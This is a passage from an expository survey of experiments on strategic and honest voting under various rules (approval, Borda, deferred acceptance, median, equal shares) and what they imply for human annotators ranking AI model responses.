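The last column overlaps with the other two because a truthful ballot was sometimes also the most profitable. Most ballots in the middle column would count as honest under a weaker definition, since the voter never approved an option while leaving out a better one. Misreporting rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

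Approving only a few favourites often worked well. In one round, an option worth 1 cent led with four votes, while options worth 25, 10, 5 and 0 cents had three each. With one winner and no ballots to come, approving only the 25-cent option puts it in a tie for first place and pays 13 cents on average. Approving the best two pays 12 cents on average, and approving the best three pays 10. A truthful ballot pays only 1 cent because it also approves the leader, which then wins outright. Across all versions of this round, only 18% of ballots were the most profitable possible, but people who approved one option too many lost very little.

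The habit worked badly in another round, where an option that would cost participants a dollar was tied for the lead. With three places to fill and no ballots to come, participants could do best by approving all the other options, including one worth nothing, to keep the bad one off the list. That ballot lost 3 cents on average, compared with 17.5 cents for a truthful one. Across the three-place versions of this round, only 20% of participants cast the best ballot. People may therefore fail to keep an unwanted response off a shortlist even when they can see the votes.

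### Voting after a poll

In real elections people rarely see individual votes, but they often see polls. Tal, Meir and Gal (2015), in *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, showed 134 people a poll and asked them to vote for one of three options worth 10, 5 and 0 cents. A computer drew the other votes at random in the poll's proportions. Participants knew the poll was unreliable, but not how unreliable.

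A few people voted almost at random, and others always voted for their favourite. Most people adjusted their votes to the poll. When the poll covered about 1,000 voters, this group cast 92% of their votes for their favourite if it was in first place and 70% if it was in second. If their favourite was last, they cast between 64% and 73% of their votes for their second choice.

Abandoning a favourite that has no chance of winning makes sense in principle, although one vote among a thousand almost never changes the result. Abandoning a favourite in second place lowers the voter's expected payment, because that candidate has the best chance of beating the leader. Many participants voted for the leader anyway. Tal and colleagues suggest that some people treat the leader as a default choice that takes no effort.

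In a second game, groups of three, five or seven people saw one another's current votes and could change their own. People who responded to the situation switched about 60% of the time when doing so would immediately have raised their payment. But on average they earned about as much as those who always voted for their favourite.

Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, looked for a formula that predicts such choices. They collected more than 14,000 decisions from 520 people in similar poll games. In their model, a voter gives each option the score

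u^α × A^(2 − α),

where u is its payment (plus a small constant, so that it is never zero), A rises from 0 to 1 with its share of the poll, and α lies between 0 and 2. She votes for the option with the highest score. At α = 2 she looks only at the payments and is always honest, and at α = 0 she always follows the leader. Suppose her favourite pays 10 cents and has an A of 0.37, while her second choice pays 5 cents and has an A of 0.53. If α is 1, the scores are 3.7 and 2.65, so she is honest. If α is 0.5, they are about 0.71 and 0.86, so she switches.

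This formula predicted people's votes better than a model in which they calculate the chance that their vote will make or break a tie. It scores each option separately, so voters don't need to think about ties. The formula's success also suggests that seeing interim totals would lead some annotators to favour whichever response is ahead, whether or not they gain from it, so a small early lead could grow into an apparent consensus.

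### Practice and complicated rules

In *Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees*, Bitan, Gal and colleagues tested whether people misreport more skilfully with practice. They used a rule that, like Kemeny's, returns the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Hundreds of people played repeated rounds with other people and computer programs, in committees of three that ranked four options. Over time, participants moved from honest rankings to more sophisticated ones, but they didn't do better, because their choices were too erratic. A program that chose the best reply to the previous round's votes outperformed them.

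How often people misreport also depends on the voting rule. In laboratory games that compare plurality, approval and Borda voting, both honest votes and votes that best serve the voter are most common under plurality and least common under Borda. The theorems correctly imply that Borda gives people reason to misreport, but people seem to be bad at doing so to their advantage.

*Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* reports a similar limit. A model of rational voters predicted individual choices very well in one-round and approval elections but poorly in two-round elections, where the best vote is harder to work out. The paper concludes that people vote strategically when the calculation is easy enough, and otherwise follow simple rules of thumb or vote honestly.

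A developer therefore can't count on a complicated rule to make annotators rank honestly. Under instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, complexity hinders strategic voting, but many people respond by swapping their two favourites. Kube and Puppe's participants made the same swap under Borda, a much simpler rule.

### Misreports that backfire, and some that help

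A lie that helps one person can hurt her if others lie too. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which either of two voters can gain by lying alone, but if both lie, the option they like least wins.

The same can happen to the four annotators in the running example who rank D C E B A. Any one of them can gain slightly under Borda by reporting D B C E A, but if all four do this, B rises to 35 points and C falls to 28, tied with A. Depending on the tie-break, the developer may then keep A and B, the two responses the four like least. To avoid this, the four would have to agree on which of them will misreport their rankings.

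Worst-case measures such as Lederer's incentive ratio depend only on the most successful lie, so they don't count lies that fail. Kube and Puppe's participants who didn't know the actual votes reported 55 false rankings, only ten of which would have improved the result for the person reporting if the others had been honest. The other 45 may still have harmed the group, since a lie that doesn't help the person who tells it can change the result for everyone else.

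Some misreports benefit the group. In Tal and colleagues' second game, some groups had a Condorcet winner that would have lost if everyone had voted for their favourite. These groups chose the Condorcet winner more often than the option with the most first-choice support, because people compromised. *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) reports simulations in which strategic voting raised voters' total benefit, especially when some types of voter cared more about the result than others. Strategic rankings can reveal how strongly people feel, which honest rankings don't show. However, Lehtinen's simulated voters maximised their expected benefit, and the people in these experiments often didn't.

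### From paid voters to paid annotators

Annotators usually know less than the participants who misreported successfully, because they don't see other people's rankings or any totals. The nearest comparison is therefore Kube and Puppe's experiment without information. If a quarter of the thirteen annotators also misreported for no good reason, that would be about three false rankings. Even one can change the result under Borda, since B overtakes A and takes second place if one of the seven who prefer A swaps A and B. But ranking real responses gives annotators something to do, so they may feel less need to change their answers than people who only had to copy down a list of payments.

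Annotators also have less reason to misreport their rankings than the participants in these experiments, whose pay depended on which option won. A contractor often earns the same whichever responses make the shortlist, and may mainly want to finish quickly. Time pressure makes people vote less strategically under plurality, though apparently not under approval voting. A hurried contractor is therefore more likely to rank carelessly than strategically, unless she is paid a bonus for agreement.

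An annotator who works on many prompts could learn to manipulate the shortlist, but only if she finds out what happened to her rankings, and annotators seldom learn which responses the developer kept. She can still pick up general patterns, for example by talking to colleagues who all like concise responses. She would then know roughly which responses are popular, but not that A leads D by a single point.

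Kube and Puppe regard their 50% rate of manipulation as an upper limit for ordinary settings, because their participants could see every vote and faced an easy calculation. That limit may not apply to activists and companies with a stake in the model's behaviour. The participants stood to gain €1.50 and had to work out for themselves how to misreport, whereas a company could pay someone to do the calculation. With five responses there are only 120 possible rankings, so a program can try them all against an estimate of the other annotators' votes.

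Members of an organised group don't need to understand the rule to misreport strategically. *Strategic voting and the borda method* predicts that in large elections, campaign managers will use polls to find the best strategy and then tell their supporters how to vote. Someone who recruits several annotators to a panel could do the same, and keep their misreports from cancelling out or backfiring.

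The experiments suggest that a developer should keep all rankings secret until everyone has submitted theirs, since people manipulate the result much less when they can't see the votes. Secrecy does less against an organised group, whose leader already knows how its members will vote, so the developer should also choose the annotators herself instead of accepting anyone who volunteers.

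## Experiments on what people understand about a rule

An annotator who can't see anyone else's ranking must decide how to rank based only on what she believes about the rule. She may have read how it works, been told that it is safe to rank honestly, or be guessing. Researchers have studied how such beliefs affect people's choices in voting, city budgeting and procedures that assign each person a prize. None of the participants in the studies below ranked a model's responses, so the findings apply to annotators only by analogy.

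### Lies that need no information

An annotator who knows the rule but nothing about the other rankings can still work out the best and worst results each ranking she could report might bring. The economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill call a profitable lie an *obvious manipulation* if its best possible result is better than honesty's best, or its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (Aziz and Lam, 2021) identifies which voting rules allow such lies.

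In a small example, three annotators rank five responses, and the developer keeps one. Each annotator's top four responses count as approved, so she effectively rejects only her last choice. The response with the most approvals wins, and ties go to whichever response comes first in the order D, A, B, C, E. The three annotators can reject at most three responses, so at least two responses get every annotator's approval, and the tie-break decides among them.

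An annotator whose true ranking is A B C D E rejects E if she is honest. D then wins unless somebody else rejects it, so her worst possible result is D. If she reports A B C E D instead, she rejects D. E can't win either, because it comes last in the tie-break and at least one other response also goes unrejected. Her worst possible result is now C. In this example the lie can never hurt her, and it helps whenever the other two don't reject D. An annotator who ranks C A B D E gains even more from rejecting D, because her favourite, C, can win only if she lies.

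With a fourth annotator, the lie stops being obvious. The other three could reject A, B and C, which would leave E as the winner. Aziz and Lam prove that when annotators approve their top k responses, an obvious manipulation exists exactly when

n ≤ (m − 2) / (m − k),

where n is the number of annotators and m the number of responses. In other words, all the rejections together must leave at least two responses untouched. This happens when responses are many, annotators are few and each annotator rejects little. Thirteen annotators who each reject one response would need a pool of at least fifteen.

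The condition guarantees only that at least one true ranking gives the annotator who holds it an obvious manipulation. In the case with three annotators and five responses, 18 of the 120 possible rankings give one. Aziz and Lam measured this share for larger pools by generating a million random rankings for each setting. With three annotators and 30 responses, the share was 65% when each annotator rejected one response, 95% when each rejected four and 50% when each rejected nine.

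These lies also depend on a fixed tie-break that the annotator knows. If the developer draws the tie-break order at random after collecting the rankings, E can win in the first example, and rejecting D no longer improves the worst possible result.

Most familiar rules have no obvious manipulations when there are at least three annotators. If a rule always picks a response that all annotators but one rank first, the others can bring about any result, whatever the remaining annotator reports. The best and worst possible results are therefore the same for every report, so a false report can't improve on a truthful one in either respect. This argument applies to instant-runoff voting and to every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner. It also applies to Borda when there are more annotators than responses, and a separate proof covers Borda with smaller panels.

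Passing this test is a weak guarantee against manipulation. Counting only first places passes, although Aziz and Lam point out that people generally consider it one of the easiest rules to manipulate. The test assumes that an annotator knows nothing about her colleagues' preferences, so it doesn't cover one who has a rough idea of what they like. Borda also passes, yet some of Kube and Puppe's participants misreported under it even when they knew nothing about the others.

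### Obvious manipulations of a list

Aziz and Lam consider only rules that select a single response. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, extend the idea of obvious manipulation to rules that select a set. Each annotator submits her favorite shortlist, and the rule selects every response that appears on enough of these lists. A rule that treats all annotators alike has no obvious manipulations if and only if the number of lists required for each response is at least 2 and at most n − 1, where n is the number of annotators.

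Suppose the developer ignores this and requires all thirteen annotators to name a response for it to make the list. One annotator would most like a list of A and B but would hate a list with B alone, perhaps because B makes sense only as a follow-up to A. If she names both, she may end up with B alone. Naming only A is an obvious lie because it rules out that list and so improves her worst possible result. If the required number is between two and twelve, the other annotators can produce any list regardless of what she names, so lying no longer improves her worst possible result.

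A rule that gives people a veto doesn't always give them an obvious reason to lie. In another of Arribillaga and Bonifacio's examples, a group keeps the current option unless everyone names the same replacement. Anyone can block a replacement by naming any other option. If she names her true favourite, the result is either that favourite or the current option, and no other answer has a better best case or a better worst case. A developer could use this rule to decide whether to replace a response already in use.

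These theorems don't cover shortlists of a fixed length, but the same reasoning works for the running example. Suppose six of the other twelve annotators rank response X first and Y second, and the other six rank Y first and X second. If they spread their lower places evenly, X and Y make the shortlist under all eight standard rules compared earlier, regardless of the thirteenth annotator's report. Since X and Y can be any two responses, every pair remains possible whatever that annotator reports. An annotator on this panel who knows nothing about the others therefore has no obvious manipulation under any of the eight rules. The successful lies described earlier all required information about the other rankings.

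### Teaching people the procedure

The most thorough test of whether it helps to explain a rule in detail uses *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that many cities and professions use to assign students to schools or doctors to hospitals. Each person ranks the places, and each place has a priority order over people. Everyone applies to their first choice. Each place provisionally goes to the applicant with the highest priority, and the rejected applicants apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone provisionally accepted earlier. The process ends when there are no more rejections.

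Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for the applicants, but many people don't see why. Suppose Ann wants prize A most and B second, and has the lowest priority for A and the highest for B. She applies for A and loses to Ben, while B provisionally goes to Cal. When Ann then applies for B, she displaces Cal. Applying for A first didn't reduce her chance of getting B, because no assignment was final.

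Under another procedure, the Boston mechanism, early assignments are final, so Ann would have lost B, her second choice, by ranking A first. Ranking B first would guarantee her B, which makes it an obvious manipulation. Someone who confuses the two procedures will misreport under deferred acceptance for a reason that would be sound under the Boston mechanism.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, ran an experiment with 542 people, partly Cornell students in a laboratory and partly Americans recruited online. Each participant competed with three computer players for four prizes worth different amounts of money. Everyone played ten rounds under the same procedure, but the researchers randomly gave participants one of five lessons beforehand:

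- the usual step-by-step procedure;
- an equivalent procedure that first works out which prizes the participant can obtain and then gives her the one she ranked highest;
- a short statement that the rankings of the others determine her obtainable prizes, and that she will receive the one she ranked highest;
- a textbook definition of strategyproofness in plain words;
- a general description that explained neither the procedure nor the property.

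None of the lessons advised participants on how to rank the prizes. The researchers measured how well participants did in the lesson and how often they ranked the prizes in order of value. After the ten rounds, the researchers used eighteen questions to test how well participants understood strategyproofness.

The usual lesson taught most participants the procedure. At the end of it, they had to calculate a complete assignment on their own, which took ten applications if they made no mistakes. On their first attempt, 76% got it exactly right, and another 8% did on their second. But the same people did hardly better on questions about strategyproofness than the group that had learned almost nothing.

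| Lesson | Average test score | At least 17 of 18 correct | Honest rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual procedure | 56% | 5% | 56% |
| Procedure with obtainable prizes | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| Short statement about obtainable prizes | 71% | 28% | 59% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 6% | 53% |
| General description | 54% | 2% | 48% |

A participant can calculate a result by following the steps for one set of rankings. To see that honesty is safe, she has to consider how the result would change if she ranked the prizes differently, for every possible set of rankings by the others. Practice with the steps doesn't prompt her to make that comparison. An annotator could likewise add up Borda scores correctly without noticing that lowering a hopeless response might help her.

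### Teaching people the property

The short statement worked best because it gives the reason an honest ranking is safe. The participant's ranking can't change which prizes are obtainable, and an honest ranking gets her the best of them. The set of obtainable prizes is a menu in the sense Wojtowicz and colleagues use for AI alignment.

One question that tested whether participants understood this described a participant who reports the ranking B A C D and receives C. It asked whether she could have received A by reporting A B C D instead. She could not, because if A had been obtainable, she would have received it instead of C, which she ranked lower. Thirteen of the eighteen questions were abstract in this way.

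The other five were true-or-false questions about what someone should do to earn the most, such as whether she should take the prizes' priority orders into account. People tended to get either all or none of these right. More than half of the participants who had learned the usual procedure got none right, because they consistently applied a mistaken theory that a clever participant adjusts her ranking to her chances, rather than guessing.

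Adding detail to the successful statement made it less effective. The lesson on the procedure with obtainable prizes included the same argument, plus full instructions for working out which prizes were obtainable. The average test score fell from 71% to 58%, and only 44% of participants got the final calculation right on their first attempt. Gonczarowski and colleagues suspect that the detail distracted participants from the important point. The textbook definition, which is mathematically equivalent to the short statement, also did worse. Participants read that no other ranking would have got them a prize they had placed higher, but the definition didn't help them see why.

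The typical session lasted 40 minutes with the short lesson, compared with 35 with the general description and 48 with the usual procedure. The lesson worked better for Cornell students than for the online group, and better for people who scored high on reasoning and attention. If only some annotators understand an explanation, they could gain an advantage over the rest.

### From knowing to acting

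The short statement raised the average test score by 17 percentage points over the general description, but it raised the share of honest rankings by only 11 points, from 48% to 59%. The group that had learned the usual procedure understood the property much less well but ranked honestly almost as often, at 56%.

The average of 59% combines two kinds of participants. Those who scored above about 75% on the test ranked honestly in 83% of rounds, compared with 46% for everyone else. Below that score, somewhat better understanding made almost no difference to honesty. In the group given the short statement, 43% scored above the threshold, compared with 5% of the uninformed group. Multiplying this 38-point difference by the difference of about 36 points in honesty gives an expected difference in honesty between the groups of at most 14 points, close to the 11 observed.

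This doesn't prove that understanding caused the honesty. Participants took the test after the ten rounds, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Someone who had ranked honestly out of habit might later have justified her choices by saying that honesty was the best policy. The practical questions, which are the easiest to answer this way, also predicted honesty better than the abstract ones. Comparing the randomly assigned lessons gives stronger evidence of causation, but it showed only the smaller average effect.

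Some economists think people submit false rankings to avoid disappointment. A person who hates to miss her first choice may avoid ranking a prize first if she is unlikely to get it, even if she knows that ranking it first is safe. This may account for some misreports, but people also misreported when they had the highest priority for their most valuable prize and were certain to receive it if they ranked it first. They failed to rank it first in 34% of such rounds, compared with 40% of all rounds. The most common false ranking swapped the first and second choices, as people also do under Borda and instant-runoff voting, so they seem to bring this habit to a rule before they look at how it works.

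Gonczarowski and colleagues designed the rounds to tempt people to misreport. They made the best prizes popular with the computer players and showed participants the priorities, so the 48% rate of honest rankings in the uninformed group isn't an estimate for ordinary annotation. They also told participants little about the results, which limited what people could learn from experience. The share of honest rankings rose over the ten rounds only in the group that had learned the short statement, by an average of 1.6 percentage points per round.

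### A voting rule described in two ways

Deferred acceptance gives each person her own prize, while a panel of annotators shares one shortlist. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023) reports a similar experiment with a voting rule, in which 200 people each voted for a number from 1 to 5. A computer cast two more votes, and the median of the three won. Each participant earned the most if her ideal number won, and less the further the winner was from it on either side.

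With such preferences, voting for one's ideal number is always best. Suppose the other two votes are 2 and 4. If the participant's ideal is 3, voting for 3 makes it win. If her ideal is 5, voting for 5 makes 4 win, and no other vote can bring the result closer to 5.

Half the participants read that the system would sort the three votes and choose the middle one. The other half read that they could get any number from the lower of the other two votes to the higher, and that the number closest to their own vote would win. The two descriptions always lead to the same winner.

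| | Middle vote wins | Closest obtainable number wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest votes | 70% | 80% |
| Honest in all ten rounds | 26% | 52% |
| No mistakes in the comprehension questions | 88% | 68% |
| Honest votes among people who made no mistakes | 70% | 87% |
| Honest votes among people who made mistakes | 67% | 65% |

The longer description was harder to follow, yet it made people vote more honestly. Among people who read it, those who made no mistakes voted honestly much more often than the rest, whereas understanding the usual description perfectly made almost no difference to how people voted. Eleven people quit while learning the longer description, compared with five for the usual one. If they quit because they were confused, the comparison makes the longer description look slightly better than it is.

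The benefit doesn't extend to every rule. The same people also bid in an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that bidding one's true value is best. Describing the auction in terms of a "price to win" didn't make them bid more honestly than the usual description did. Eighteen people who read the "price to win" version thought they would pay their own bid, compared with eight who read the usual one. A developer should therefore try an explanation on a few annotators before relying on it, and test whether they know what to do as well as whether they can repeat the steps.

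The median also has a narrower use than ranking. It suits questions whose answers have a natural order, such as how long a response should be, and preferences that decline steadily on both sides of an ideal. The five responses that the thirteen annotators ranked have no such order, so the median can't be used to choose among them.

### False beliefs about the rule

The same false ranking can help an annotator under one rule and hurt her under another. The annotator whose true ranking is E C D B A gains under Borda by reporting D C E B A. Suppose she lies because she thinks that supporting an unpopular response wastes her vote. If the developer instead draws one annotator at random and keeps that annotator's top two responses, the same lie can only hurt her, by replacing E, her favourite, with D. Her belief about wasted votes is wrong for this rule, and it leads her to misreport when she has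 nothing to gain from it.

A false belief can also keep people honest. Suppose the same annotator thinks that Borda can't be manipulated, perhaps because she assumes that the developer uses rankings only to measure quality. The developer then gets her true ranking, but she misses the gain from misreporting it.

Honest rankings therefore don't show that annotators understand the rule or that the rule is safe. They may depend on a misunderstanding that ends once someone explains how the points work. Annotators can also misreport when the rule doesn't reward lying. If many of them do so under a strategyproof rule, the problem is the explanation, and changing the rule may not solve it.

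A developer can't truthfully give annotators the statement about obtainable results under Borda or ranked pairs, because it is true only of strategyproof rules. She also can't say that misreporting under Borda never helps. She could say that an annotator who doesn't know the other rankings has no reason to expect a lie to help. Under Borda, this is true if the annotator considers all possible rankings by the others equally likely, but not if she knows that her colleagues prefer concise responses.

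Another option is to advise people directly to rank honestly. Earlier experiments that Gonczarowski and colleagues review generally found that this makes people more honest, though some still misreport. Advice works only if people trust the person who gives it. The short statement also requires some trust, because it doesn't explain how the rule determines the obtainable prizes, so participants can't check it. In another experiment, on a strategyproof auction, the researchers added a quiz question about how participants could earn the most. This raised honest bidding substantially, perhaps because people who work out the answer themselves don't have to trust anyone else.

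### Judging whether a result is fair

People can consider a rule fair without being able to calculate its results. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) tested this with participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of their city's budget. They asked 180 students in Zurich to take part in a fictional vote on 24 local projects.

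Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which Yang and colleagues call the *greedy* rule. Under the *method of equal shares*, each voter receives an equal part of the budget, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it together. Suppose each of the thirteen annotators approves her top two responses. The greedy rule keeps A and B, with seven approvals each. For equal shares, give every annotator one unit and let each of the two places cost 6.5. The seven who approve A and B pay for A, assuming it wins the tie with B, and have half a unit left between them. The other six all approve C but are half a unit short, so the rule raises everyone's budget slightly until they can afford it, and the shortlist is A and C.

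The students saw the results of both rules for simulated voters, under the labels A and B. For half of the students, the simulated voters had chosen projects at random, and the two results were similar. For the others, the voters had strong preferences for certain districts and types of project, and the results differed a lot. The students rated how fair each result was, how satisfied they were with it and how much they trusted the method behind it. They then saw one of three explanations before answering again:

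- a description of about 100 words of how each rule works, with a diagram;
- graphs of how much of the spending each simulated voter had approved;
- charts comparing each district's and each category's share of the money with its share of the voters.

Student participants considered equal shares fairer than the greedy rule. This suggests that a developer can use a rule that protects minorities without losing people's approval, even though the rule is harder to explain. But the participants were judging results for imaginary voters. An annotator whose favourite response misses the shortlist because of such a rule may judge the rule less generously.

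The description of the rules explains how votes become a result, while the graphs and charts show who benefited, which people can understand without knowing the rule. Neither covers whether a voter could have gained by misreporting. The method of equal shares can reward misreporting because it allows the same free riding as proportional approval voting. Someone could therefore follow the explanation, approve of the result and trust the method while being wrong about whether honesty is in her interest.

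In an unpublished study that Yang and colleagues describe, Rosenfeld and Talmon asked 215 people about fairness without naming any rule. They showed each person how much five voters valued five projects and asked which projects she would fund if in charge. They also asked for opinions on general principles, such as funding the most approved projects or giving every voter at least one project she approved. These two principles both sound reasonable, but they conflict in the example with top-two approvals, where the first gives A and B and the second rules that pair out because six annotators approve neither. Asking annotators to choose between shortlists therefore reveals more than asking whether they agree with a principle.

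### What people think of giving rankings

Each Zurich student also voted on the same projects in six formats, including approving any number, choosing exactly five, ranking five and dividing ten points. The students found approving and ranking the easiest. They thought ranking and dividing ten points captured their preferences best, and ranking five was the clear favourite when they had to recommend a format to a city. Everyone used the formats in the same order, so practice may have helped the later ones, including ranking.

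Fairstein, Benadè and Gal reached a different conclusion in a study of more than 1,800 online workers, which Yang and colleagues also describe. Choosing up to five projects took the least time and got the highest ratings for ease and for capturing people's preferences. However, each worker tried and rated only one format, whereas the students could compare formats directly. Workers who gave rankings also had to rank every project, up to 20 in all, instead of only their top five. Together, the studies suggest that people like short rankings and find long ones a burden. A developer with 20 responses might get more careful answers by asking for the top five, although several of the fairness guarantees described earlier require complete rankings.

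OpenAssistant's guidelines explained how to state preferences but not how the rule would combine them, so volunteers had to guess whether they would gain by lowering a reply they disliked. The experiments with prizes and numbers suggest that many people guess wrongly. Arena explains its rating method to visitors. But like the participants who had learned the steps of deferred acceptance, a visitor who understands the method may still not know whether an honest vote is in her interest.
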